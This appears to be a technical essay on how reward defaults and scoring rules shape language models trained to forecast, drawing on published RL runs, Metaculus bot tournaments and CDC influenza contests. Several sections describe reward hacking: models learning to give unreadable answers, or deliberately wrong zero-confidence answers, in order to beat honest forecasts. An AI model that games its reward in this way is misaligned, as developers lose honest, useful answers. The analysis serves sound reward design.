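Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question four times, and the reward is the log score. Three answers give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the program can't read the fourth. The table shows each answer's advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation, when the default reward for an unreadable answer is 0 and when it is −8.

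| Answer | Default 0, event doesn't happen | Default 0, event happens | Default −8, event doesn't happen | Default −8, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.07 | −1.02 | +2.07 | +0.98 |
| 20% | −0.05 | −0.33 | +1.95 | +1.67 |
| 30% | −0.19 | +0.08 | +1.81 | +2.08 |
| Unreadable | +0.17 | +1.28 | −5.83 | −4.72 |

With a default of 0, an unreadable answer has the highest advantage whatever the outcome, because the logarithm of a probability can't be above zero. The best policy is therefore never to answer. A model may take a long time to find this policy, since a group in which every answer is readable gives no information about the default. If one answer in 500 is unreadable, about 94% of groups of 32 contain none. But each unreadable answer makes more of them likely, so the problem accelerates.

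In theory, the default only needs to be below −0.69, not as low as −8, to make honest answers worthwhile. A forecast of 50% always scores −0.69, and a calibrated forecaster never expects to do worse than that. But models in training are often badly calibrated. One that says 1% when events happen 20% of the time scores −0.93 on average. With a default of −0.8, training would favour unreadable answers over these forecasts, even though a forecast of 20% would score better than either. A default below the worst possible valid score removes this risk.

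A very low default shrinks the differences in advantage between readable answers in standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the event doesn't happen and the group contains only the three readable answers, the advantages of the 10% and 20% forecasts differ by 1.15. Adding the unreadable answer at −8 cuts the difference to 0.035, so the model learns from the group to write a readable number but almost nothing about which number to write. Without the division, the difference is 0.12 in both cases.

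### Defaults in published training runs

Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scores as rewards and set the default for each no higher than the reward for the worst valid forecast. With the clipped log score, for example, the worst valid forecast earned about −6.9 and an unreadable answer earned −8. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe for training models on prediction-market questions, gives malformed answers 0 under a Brier reward. That reward appears to be one minus the squared error, since a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.75.

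| Training run | Reward for a readable forecast | Worst valid reward | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, log | log score, clipped | −6.9 | −8 |
| Turtel and colleagues, Brier | minus the squared error | about −1 | −1 |
| Turtel and colleagues, spherical | spherical score | about 0 | 0 |
| Thinking Machines | one minus the squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Khan and colleagues | 1 for the right range, plus one minus the Brier score or CRPS | 0 | 0 |

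Zero is a safe default in the last three rows because valid rewards there can't be negative. Subtracting 1 from every valid reward in the Thinking Machines recipe would leave the best forecast unchanged, but a malformed answer would then earn as much as a perfect one.

The two scales are easy to mix up. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used minus the squared error as the reward, so a perfect forecast scores 0, and gave −1 to any answer without a readable probability. The paper also describes an additional program that checks the quality of the text, where any formatting error "zeroes the reward". If this applied to the whole reward, a formatting error would earn the best possible score, but it may apply only to the part that depends on text quality.

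For evaluation, the same researchers gave unreadable answers a Brier score of 0.25, the score of a 50% forecast. That is a reasonable substitute for a missing forecast, but it would be risky in training. A model that forecasts 90% for events that happen 60% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.33, so it would score better by giving unreadable answers.

Unreadable answers were rare in the runs that reported them. Thinking Machines' two models failed to give a valid probability in about 4 and 28 of 2,048 validation answers before training, and in none after. In the five-score comparison, the untrained model failed once in 4,825 answers. The models trained on the log, Brier and Beta(2,8) scores never failed, and the one trained on Beta(8,8) failed 13 times. That model wrote by far the longest answers, averaging about 2,700 tokens (pieces of text), so it may sometimes have reached the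 length limit. Missing answers this rare can't have changed measured calibration much. All of these runs had safe defaults, so they don't show how quickly a model would learn to exploit an unsafe one.

A model can also give a readable number after unreadable text. In the 2025 experiments, standard GRPO without extra safeguards put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, including some at exactly 0 or 1. Dividing by the standard deviation should encourage this kind of overconfidence. Removing the division reduced the share to 7.9%, but some answers then switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-sentence. A reward that depends only on the final number gives a model no direct incentive to write coherent text before it. Turtel and colleagues therefore added penalties for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text and missing explanations. With these penalties and a larger set of questions,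 gibberish became less common and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

### Opting out with a wrong answer

A model can also earn a fixed reward with an answer that is perfectly readable. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer a question and state a confidence q that the answer is correct. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

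c − (q − c)².

The model's reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence, it gets no point and no penalty, so its reward is 0. That 0 works like a default score for not trying, although no developer chose it.

Whether opting out is worthwhile depends on the score. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, and the model reports this honestly. Its expected reward is

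with the Brier score: p − p(1 − p) = p²

with the log score: p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Probability that the answer is correct | Expected reward, Brier version | Expected reward, log version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

In the log version, a sincere answer has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong one only if it is more than about 65% likely to be correct. When two answers are both less than 27% likely to be correct, the model earns a higher expected reward by choosing the less likely one. In the Brier version, a more likely answer always has a higher expected reward.

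The difference comes from the size of the calibration penalty relative to the value of a correct answer. If a correct answer is worth λ points instead of 1, a small increase in p changes the expected reward at the rate λ − (1 − 2p) with the Brier score and λ − ln((1 − p)/p) with the log score. The Brier rate is never negative if λ is at least 1, but the log rate is negative for small enough p, however large λ is. Raising λ reduces the problem. At λ = 5, sincere answers have a higher expected reward than opting out if they are more than about 1.8% likely to be correct. If a developer also clipped the confidence at 0.1%, λ = 6.9 would remove the problem completely. The Brier version can also fail when λ is small. If a correct answer were worth only half a point, opting out would have the higher expected reward whenever p was below 50%.

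Damani and colleagues tested both versions on a toy task designed to keep the model uncertain. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence. The log-trained model soon gave that answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0%, but its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.00, the best possible score. The Brier-trained model predicted the right option 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

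No such collapse occurred on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The log version reached 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. With 1,000 test questions, chance could explain the gap in accuracy. The researchers think that collapse depends on the data and model size. The prompt probably mattered too, because training can reinforce only what the model already writes at least occasionally, and the toy task's prompt offered a way to earn the fixed reward without a usable answer.

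When the reward was for calibration alone (λ = 0), the model collapsed on HotpotQA as well, giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Applying the calibration reward only to the text after the answer prevented this. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

### Rewards for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models score abstention the same as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that if a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They argue that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after training, since developers optimise them for such tests.

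They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 points for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* uses the same rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*, calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

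Training a model to follow such thresholds proved difficult. TruthRL, a method from 2025, always deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so its threshold is fixed at 50%. Another method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt, but the model made errors at about the same rate whatever the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Most groups in their training runs contained only one or two different rewards. When there are two, the division removes the size of the gap between them, which encodes the threshold.

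For example, suppose that a model abstains in seven of eight answers and attempts the question in one. After the division, the attempt has an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.11 points (a 10% threshold) or 9 points (a 90% threshold). Training therefore encourages the attempt whenever it is more than 50% likely to be correct. Without the division, the advantages at the 90% threshold are +0.875 and −7.875, so training encourages the attempt only when it is more than 90% likely to be correct.

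He and colleagues removed the division, which exposed a second problem. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1, so a few wrong answers at high thresholds can dominate the update. They therefore multiplied all the rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a correct answer at a 90% threshold earned 0.1 and a wrong one earned −0.9.

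Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. If these averages came from a single pool of questions, wrong answers would have fallen from about 26% to 10% of all questions, and correct ones from 55% to 41%. The model was still overconfident about when to answer, because its 81% accuracy was below the 90% threshold.

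*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

A model can learn when to abstain without learning to report calibrated confidence across the full range. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, then asked it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training with the Brier term. They also warn that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, which would prevent it from learning to answer them.

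### Defaults for continuous distributions

No published experiment appears to have tested a fixed default under a log-density reward for numeric questions, so the case for caution is theoretical. In the closest experiment, on GPU programs, Khan and colleagues had a model divide its probability among eight ranges. The rewards were bounded, and the lowest was zero.

A forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question guarantees a minimum score, but no density forecast does, and a density forecast's score also depends on the unit. A calibrated forecast of Tesla's deliveries with a standard deviation of 20,000 cars has an expected score of −4.4 if the reward uses density per thousand cars, and −11.3 if it uses density per car. A default score of −8 would discourage unreadable answers in the first case and reward them in the second, while a default of 0 would reward them in both.

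A model trained with a zero default on numeric questions could therefore learn to answer only where it can report a high density. The distributions it reports would then be narrower, as happens with selective skipping in a contest.

Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Suppose the model reports a standard deviation of 20,000 cars, but its errors have a standard deviation of 60,000. Its average log score, with density measured per thousand cars, is −8.4, which is lower than the −8 for an unreadable answer. Reporting the correct standard deviation would raise the average to −5.5. But if all the readable answers in a group are equally narrow, training has no wider forecast to reinforce, and on average it favours the unreadable answer.

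Developers can reduce the risk by measuring density relative to a flat forecast over the question's range and adding a floor. With a floor of 0.01, for example, no readable forecast can score below −4.6, so a default of −5 is safe in any unit. In their comparison run with a squared-error reward, Park and colleagues used no fixed default and gave an unreadable answer the lowest reward in its batch. This default adapts to the unit, but in a batch that mixes units, the question with the largest errors would set the penalty for all the others.

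Training needs a default score only if a program has to read a finished answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) still depends on one, because its model writes out several answers with a confidence for each. A separate format reward keeps the answers distinct and, on questions with one correct answer, keeps the total confidence at or below 100%. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) needs no default because it calculates the distribution from the model's probabilities for each successive digit. The method allows only digits at each position, so every output is a valid number, and it can train the model on either the likelihood or the CRPS without sampling an answer.

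## Numeric questions in Metaculus's AI forecasting tournaments

Metaculus uses a log-density score in its tournaments for forecasting bots and gives skipped questions a default score of zero. The bots use language models to research questions and submit forecasts without human help. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus added numeric ones in early 2025, according to Wilson and Bash. The bots' makers decide how to turn a model's output into a distribution, and they can change their methods when they see the scores. They also change models, prompts and research tools, so the tournaments provide observational rather than experimental evidence.

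### Limits on a single score

The usual Metaculus rules apply: peer scores are summed, with zero for skipped questions, and prizes depend on the square of the total. The log score behind these totals is bounded in practice, because Metaculus adds 0.01 to every density and allows a maximum of about 35. The limits of the baseline score follow from its formula:

lowest: 100 × (ln 0.01 − ln 1)/2 = −230

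highest: 100 × (ln 35 − ln 0.9)/2 = +183.

The lowest score is possible on a question with closed ends, and the highest on one with two open ends.

The floor starts to matter about three standard deviations from the centre of a typical forecast. If a normal distribution has a standard deviation of 5% of the range, an outcome five standard deviations from the centre scores 6.7 nats less than one at the centre. Without the floor, the difference would be 12.5 nats. The penalty is still large. If a bot's density at the outcome is at the floor and the others' average log score corresponds to a density of 2, the bot's peer score is about −265, enough to cancel what the winner of the Spring 2026 tournament gained, on average, from 14 questions.

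The upper limit on density used to be looser for bots than for people. A bot submits its forecast as a cumulative curve with 201 points, which divide the range into 200 bins. Bots could put up to 59% of their probability in one bin, a density of 118. For Spring 2026, Metaculus announced that it would lower this limit to 20%, a density of 40, to match the limit for people using the website. It expected the change to affect only a small minority of forecasts.

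Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put little or no probability inside the question's range. If the bot doesn't submit another forecast, it gets a zero for that question, which is the average peer score. A rejected forecast can therefore score higher than a bad one that is accepted, just as an unreadable answer can in training. Metaculus acknowledges that the rule spares bots a penalty for their worst numeric forecasts. Some of its own bots, especially those running weaker models, made such forecasts.

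### Why Metaculus ranks bots by their total

The Spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, about 31% of them numeric. Each question was open for 90 minutes. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed and ranked the bots by the sum of their scores. The next table shows five of the top ten bots, with the number of answers calculated from each bot's total and average scores.

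| Place | Bot | Questions answered | Average peer score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 288 | 18.9 | 5,442 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 290 | 18.3 | 5,293 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 18.3 | 4,162 |
| 7 | pgodzinai | 297 | 13.5 | 4,002 |
| 8 | CumulativeBot | 246 | 16.0 | 3,942 |

Preseen-Chestnut had the same average as the runner-up but finished three places lower because it answered 62 fewer questions. winstonBot and futuresearch both had averages that would have put them in the top five, but winstonBot came 21st because it answered only 137 questions, and futuresearch came 41st because it answered only 51. To match the winner's total, winstonBot would have needed an average of about 40, and futuresearch about 107.

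Metaculus says it uses the sum because bots with few answers may have high averages through luck, and because a sum encourages bots to answer more questions, which makes their averages more precise. The published confidence intervals for the top ten bots support the concern about luck. They imply that scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of roughly 35 points, so an average over 51 questions is uncertain by about 10 points either way, compared with 4 points over 297. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus had given the same reasons after two bots with top-five averages finished 22nd and 24th.

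Prizes depend on the square of a bot's score, but this gives the leading bots little reason to gamble. If the winner's true average score was close to its observed average, variance contributed only about 1% of its expected squared score.

### Missing forecasts

A bot should skip a question under this rule if it expects to score below the other bots. There is little sign that bots skipped questions deliberately. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own, which answered 307 of the 327 questions on average, including 30 that it later annulled. It attributes the missing answers to causes such as outages at model providers and badly formatted responses. Missing answers can greatly reduce a good bot's score. According to Metaculus (2026), the maker of one leading bot, nostreambot, estimated that it lost about 150 points by missing 10 questions.

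One maker introduced a rule that resembles selective skipping. In a Metaculus survey, the maker said the bot refused to forecast when its research had found too little. Such a rule probably removes questions on which an honest distribution would be wide, so the submitted forecasts would be narrower on average. The bot fell from 20th place in the autumn to about 63rd in the spring. The maker thinks missed forecasts probably hurt its score, but had also added several other features, including one that pushed probabilities towards 0 or 100%.

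A human entrant's results show how large the incentive to skip numeric questions can be. Entropic Thoughts' *Retrospective* describes a blogger's results in a three-month Metaculus tournament, which used an older scoring rule that gave zero for matching the crowd's median forecast. The blogger averaged −0.026 on yes-or-no questions and −0.073 on continuous ones, where they had often treated plausible outcomes as impossible. They lost almost as many points in total on about 12 continuous questions as on 38 yes-or-no questions. Among the 78 entrants who had taken part in at least a quarter of the tournament, the blogger placed at the 56th percentile, but would have placed at the 73rd by skipping every continuous question.

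The blogger decided to get better at continuous questions instead of avoiding them. Entropic Thoughts reports that the blogger was a little more careful in the next tournament and averaged +0.002 on these questions. The blogger may have widened their distributions after bad scores. But their average on yes-or-no questions also rose, from −0.026 to +0.034, so general improvement, easier questions or luck could explain much of the change.

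### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom it chooses for their records on the site. It picks the bots by their results on questions that the Pros don't answer, then combines each team's forecasts and subtracts the Pros' log score from the bots'. A negative score means the Pros did better. The table shows the results that Metaculus published for the second quarter of 2025 and for Spring 2026.

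| Question type | Q2 2025: score | Questions | Spring 2026: score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | 55 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | 17 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | 21 | +3.47 | 21 |
| All | −20.03 | 93 | −1.25 | 99 |

The overall Spring 2026 figure includes six more numeric questions, which probably had a short list of possible values. If Metaculus halves these scores on numeric questions, as it seems to do with peer scores, the probability density that the bot team assigned to the outcome was typically 37% lower than the Pros' in 2025 and 7% higher in 2026.

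Metaculus warns readers not to put much weight on the results for separate question types because the samples are small. It published no confidence intervals for the numeric scores, which also failed a normality test. If numeric scores vary about as much as the rest, the standard error would be about 9 points in 2025 and 4 in 2026. The bots' lead of 3.47 points is smaller than its standard error, so it does not show that they were better than the Pros. Their improvement of almost 27 points is about 2.7 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, the two tournaments had different questions and bots.

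The bots may have scored better because they found more recent figures and improved their central estimates. Their makers also had newer models. The better score therefore doesn't show that the bots' distributions became wider or better calibrated. Metaculus had noted that the Pros tended to lead by more on questions that weren't yes-or-no, but in Spring 2026 this was no longer true of numeric questions.

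The combined forecasts also don't show how wide the individual ones were. Metaculus averages each team's numeric distributions, and the average is wider when members disagree. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so they may have disagreed less than the bots. Ten bots could each be overconfident and still have a well-calibrated average. In Spring 2026, averaging seemed to help across all question types. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

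The Pros beat the bots on 64% of questions in Spring 2026, but their average lead was only 1.25 points because many of the bots' wins were larger. A slightly overconfident team produces the same pattern against a calibrated one, so this might suggest that the Pros were a little too confident or the bots too cautious. Differences in what the teams knew could also explain it, and the results cover all question types, not just numeric ones.

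### Percentiles, smoothing and spikes

A language model usually outputs only a few features of its distribution, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the bot maker's program has to fill in the rest. The method the program uses can affect the tails even if the model's output stays the same.

GreeneiBot2, the Spring 2026 winner, builds its cumulative curves from percentiles and spikes, according to its maker. Metaculus passed on this description without suggesting that the method explained the bot's success. nostreambot, which came 11th and was the best bot with public code, draws a smooth curve through its percentiles. According to No-Stream's documentation in *Metaculus Forecasting Bot*, it uses PCHIP interpolation, which joins points with cubic curves and keeps the cumulative curve from falling. The documentation also lists "tail spreading", which presumably moves some probability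 further out. The Q2 2025 winner used the same kind of smoothing. Another maker replaced percentiles with a mean and standard deviation and reported better results.

Spikes are the clearest case of bot makers shaping distributions to suit the log score. Metaculus sometimes launched a question as continuous even though the answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Some bot makers responded by putting all their probability in spikes at the whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". In the GitHub discussion *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, a user works through a simpler case in which the only possible answers are 0, 1 and 2, all equally likely.

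A flat forecast on that question has a baseline score of zero. Putting a third of the probability in each of three of the 200 bins gives a density of about 67 at the outcome and a baseline score of about +210. The 20% limit on each bin reduces the score to about +184. The gain is smaller when there are more possible answers. On an aircraft question with answers from 0 to 150, spikes can raise a smooth forecast's score by at most about 0.28 nats, or 14 points.

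These spikes are consistent with honest reporting, since a forecaster who knows that the answer is a whole number believes that fractions are impossible. Metaculus objects that they inflate scores without showing forecasting skill and favour bots, because people have to draw their distributions by hand. It converts such questions to a discrete format when it notices the problem. Spikes also complicate research on width, because they raise the log score but leave the 90% interval almost unchanged, so a high numeric score can result from better spikes rather than a better choice of width.

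### One maker's attempt at wider distributions

A bot maker who answered the spring survey widened the bot's normal distributions by multiplying their standard deviation, but stopped about halfway through the tournament. The maker told Metaculus that the change had hurt calibration in the tails, and that many of the bot's mistakes came from underestimating the variance or lacking the latest figure.

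These statements are compatible because a multiplier applied to every forecast also widens those that were already wide enough. Suppose that 80% of a bot's forecasts have the right width and the other 20% have half the right width. Multiplying every standard deviation by 1.26 gives the best average log score, a gain of 0.065 nats per question. Doubling them instead loses 0.09 nats per question. The maker didn't say how large the multiplier was. Half a season contains fewer than 50 numeric questions, so luck may also have influenced the decision.

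One bot maker told its bot to assume that 2026 would be more chaotic than the previous two decades. This might widen the bot's distributions, but the maker didn't test it. Another switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through and found it overconfident. One maker wrote that many bots would benefit from capping their predictions, but gave no evidence.

### The bot-maker survey

Metaculus compared bot makers' answers with their bots' average peer scores in Spring 2026. To limit the effect of luck, it calculated correlations only for bots that had answered at least 100 scored questions. Two of the features, capping and extremizing, concern how confident a forecast can be. Capping limits predictions to a maximum and minimum, while extremizing uses code to make them more extreme, usually by moving probabilities towards 0 or 100%.

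| Feature | Correlation with average peer score | p-value | p-value adjusted for 33 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping | −0.03 | 0.853 | 0.958 |
| Extremizing | −0.30 | 0.055 | 0.365 |

None of the 33 correlations, including these two, is statistically significant after the adjustment. With 41 bots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to +0.28 for capping and from about −0.56 to +0.01 for extremizing. The survey therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm from capping, and it gives weak evidence that extremizing hurts.

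An earlier survey had seemed to support capping. Metaculus reports that among prize winners in the Fall 2025 tournament, capping had a correlation of +0.48 with score (p = 0.005). About 47% of the top 15 winners capped their predictions, compared with 29% of the lower half. Metaculus suggests that one confident mistake can erase a season's gains, while a correct extreme forecast adds little to the score. This explanation makes sense under a log score, but the spring result doesn't support it. The surveys aren't directly comparable, because the fall figure covers only winners and the spring figure covers all bots with enough answers.

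Both surveys provide even less evidence about numeric distributions. The performance measure combines all question types, and most questions weren't numeric. A cap on a yes-or-no probability also has no obvious equivalent for the width of a distribution. The meaning of "extremize" varies too. The maker who multiplied standard deviations called this extremizing, although widening a distribution makes the forecast less confident. Makers could therefore have answered yes whether they narrowed or widened their numeric forecasts.

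Other differences between bots could also produce or hide a correlation. Bots that used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42), as did bots whose makers had spent more hours on them (0.32). If makers with weaker models were more likely to extremize, the practice would look harmful even if it had no effect. The survey was mandatory only for prize winners. Metaculus presents it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

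### Two aggregates of the same human forecasts

Comparing two aggregates of human forecasts isolates overconfidence better than the bot surveys do, because both aggregates used the same Metaculus users' forecasts on the same questions about AI. The Community Prediction is the site's usual time-weighted median. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with better records and then extremizes the result.

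| Measure | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.182 |
| CRPS, 88 continuous questions (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| Log score, continuous questions (higher is better) | 0.969 | 0.842 |

Metaculus calculated the CRPS after rescaling each question's range to 0 to 1, and a flat forecast scored 0.172. The log scores come from a comment on the analysis. Metaculus replied that the two aggregates were roughly on par under the CRPS and that the log-score gap came mainly from overconfidence. On the continuous questions with the worst scores, the Community Prediction was already overconfident, and extremizing made this worse. The extra overconfidence had little effect on a CRPS that was already bad, but it could greatly increase the log penalty.

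This fits the theoretical difference between the two scores. If one normal forecast has the right width and another is 73% as wide, their log scores differ by about 0.127 nats on average, which matches the gap between the aggregates if Metaculus used natural logarithms. The narrower forecast's CRPS is only about 2% worse. The Metaculus Prediction's CRPS was 7% worse, so its central estimates may also have been slightly less accurate, or its width errors may have been concentrated on a few questions.

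In this comparison, log scores gave a stronger reason than CRPS to choose the less extreme aggregate. The comparison doesn't show that extremizing alone caused the difference, because the Metaculus Prediction also weighted users differently. The same combination of weighting and extremizing improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions, so a developer who tested a correction on those questions could choose one that makes numeric forecasts too narrow.

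### Could a tournament select for width?

The next table converts the log score lost through a wrong width into peer points, to show how much width could affect the ranking. It assumes that a bot's numeric forecasts are normal with the right centre, that 31% of questions are numeric and that Metaculus halves numeric peer scores. It ignores the floor, which makes very little difference at these widths.

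| Reported spread divided by true spread | Average peer score lost over all questions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 points |
| 0.8 | 0.9 points |
| 1.25 | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 4.9 points |

The top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with 95% confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide on average. A bot whose forecasts were half the right width would have lost enough points to fall well down the ranking. One whose forecasts were 80% of the right width would have lost less than a point, which luck could easily offset. A season this size can therefore select against severe overconfidence and, less strongly, against very wide forecasts, but it can barely detect small errors in width.

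Even so, the winners' distributions could be narrower than the other bots' because the winners had better information. Suppose two bots are both calibrated, but one has found better information and reports a spread of 10% of the range while the other reports 14%. The better-informed bot scores 0.34 nats higher per question on average. Developers who copied the width of its forecasts without its research would make their own bots overconfident. To distinguish better information from overconfidence, researchers need both the width of the bots' intervals and the share of outcomes that fell inside them.

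Metaculus doesn't appear to have published either figure for the bots. In summarising its recalibration study, Metaculus reports improvements in the Brier score of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, but gives no result for numeric ones. None of the 20 posts about its AI benchmark that Metaculus listed in mid-2026 had a title about the calibration or coverage of numeric forecasts. The Summer 2026 tournament, which Metaculus (2026) scheduled to start on 18 May with 300 to 500 questions and no new question types, doesn't appear to have produced either figure.

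The tournament results also can't show whether a bot's training affected the width of its distributions. Mantic, which trained a model with a Brier reward, came fourth in Spring 2026. But Metaculus notes that the company's tournament entries may not have used that model, and most other bot makers used commercial models whose training rewards are unknown.

One season would be enough to detect severe overconfidence in a single bot. With about 92 numeric questions, the coverage of calibrated 90% intervals has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so coverage of 80% would be clearly too low. Combining all 173 bots would improve this precision less than combining 173 independent bots, because a surprising outcome can fall outside most of their intervals at once. Metaculus's own bots would be the best place to start. They used nearly the same prompt and didn't change during the season,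 so researchers could compare their interval widths and coverage on the same questions without different makers' decisions affecting the results. Metaculus shares its data with researchers on request.

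## Influenza and Kaggle contests with limited log scores

Metaculus limits its log score by setting a minimum density, whereas FluSight, the influenza forecasting contest that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started in the 2013–14 season, clipped the score itself. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, teams forecast the share of outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness over the next four weeks, as well as when the season would start, when it would peak and how high the peak would be. For each forecast, a team divided its probability among bins. The bins for timing were one week wide. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the bins for illness were a tenth of a percentage point wide up to 13%, with a single bin for anything higher.

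### A worst score of −10

An early version of the rules, CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, defined a team's score as the natural logarithm of the total probability the team had given to the correct bin and its two neighbours. For example, if a team gave 20%, 30% and 10% to the season starting in weeks 44, 45 and 46, and the season started in week 45, the team would have scored ln 0.6, or −0.51.

A forecast that gave zero probability to all three bins scored −10. Missed weeks and unusable forecasts, such as those with probabilities adding up to more than 1.1, also scored −10. Missing a week was therefore about as bad as submitting the worst valid forecast, so teams had no reason to skip weeks. With 30 bins, a flat forecast would usually have scored ln(3/30), or −2.3. A team that averaged −0.5 on 24 forecasts and missed a 25th would have averaged −0.88 overall.

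Under CDC's early wording of the rule, only a probability of exactly zero scored −10. A team that gave the actual outcome 0.001% would have scored −11.5, worse than a team that gave it zero. Later descriptions fix this by raising every score below −10 to −10, but the clipped score still slightly rewards reporting zero for very unlikely bins.

### Credit for neighbouring bins

The credit for neighbouring bins, which made this a "multibin" log score, distorted the incentives far more than the clipping did. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) reports that CDC counted one bin on each side of the correct bin for every target that season. For the next three seasons, CDC counted five bins on each side for illness levels, so a forecast within half a percentage point counted as accurate. The organisers wanted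 to measure accuracy that mattered in practice. The tolerance also made scores less sensitive to later corrections of the illness data.

Johannes Bracher, a statistician then at the University of Zurich, objected in a 2019 letter to the journal *PNAS*. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, gives the full argument. If the score counts d bins on each side of the outcome y, then

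multibin score = ln(p₍y−d₎ + … + p₍y+d₎).

Blurring a forecast means sharing each bin's probability equally among itself and its d neighbours on either side. The blurred forecast gives the outcome a probability equal to the sum above divided by 2d + 1, so the multibin score is the ordinary log score of the blurred forecast plus the constant ln(2d + 1). Since the ordinary log score is proper, a forecaster does best by reporting a distribution narrower than their belief, chosen so that its blurred version is as close as possible to that belief.

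In Bracher's simplest example, a forecaster thinks the season is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5. The score counts one neighbouring week on each side, so an honest report has an expected score of −0.27. Claiming to be certain of week 4 scores 0, the best possible score, whichever of the three weeks is the peak. The next table gives two of Bracher's other examples.

| Forecast | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Expected multibin score |
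|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First belief | 8.3% | 25% | 33.3% | 25% | 8.3% | −0.447 |
| Best report | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | −0.375 |
| Second belief | 60% | 20% | 12.5% | 5% | 2.5% | −0.417 |
| Best report | 0% | 91% | 0% | 9% | 0% | −0.256 |

In the second case the forecaster gives zero to the week they consider most likely, because week 3 earns credit for it.

How much the report narrows depends on the size of the tolerance relative to the forecaster's uncertainty. Blurring over d bins on each side adds d(d + 1)/3 to the variance, measured in squared bins, which is 10 when d = 5. Suppose a forecaster's belief about illness levels has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, or 5 bins, and so a variance of 25. The forecaster should aim for a report with a variance of about 15, which makes the reported standard deviation 23% too small. If both distributions are roughly normal,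 the reported 90% intervals cover about 80% of outcomes. For a belief with twice the standard deviation, the reported standard deviation is only 5% too small.

Bracher also tested the argument on real national forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016–17. He treated each forecast as the team's belief, calculated the report with the best expected multibin score, and scored that report against what happened. The altered forecasts scored better than the originals on all seven targets.

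| Target | Original forecasts | Altered forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Illness 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
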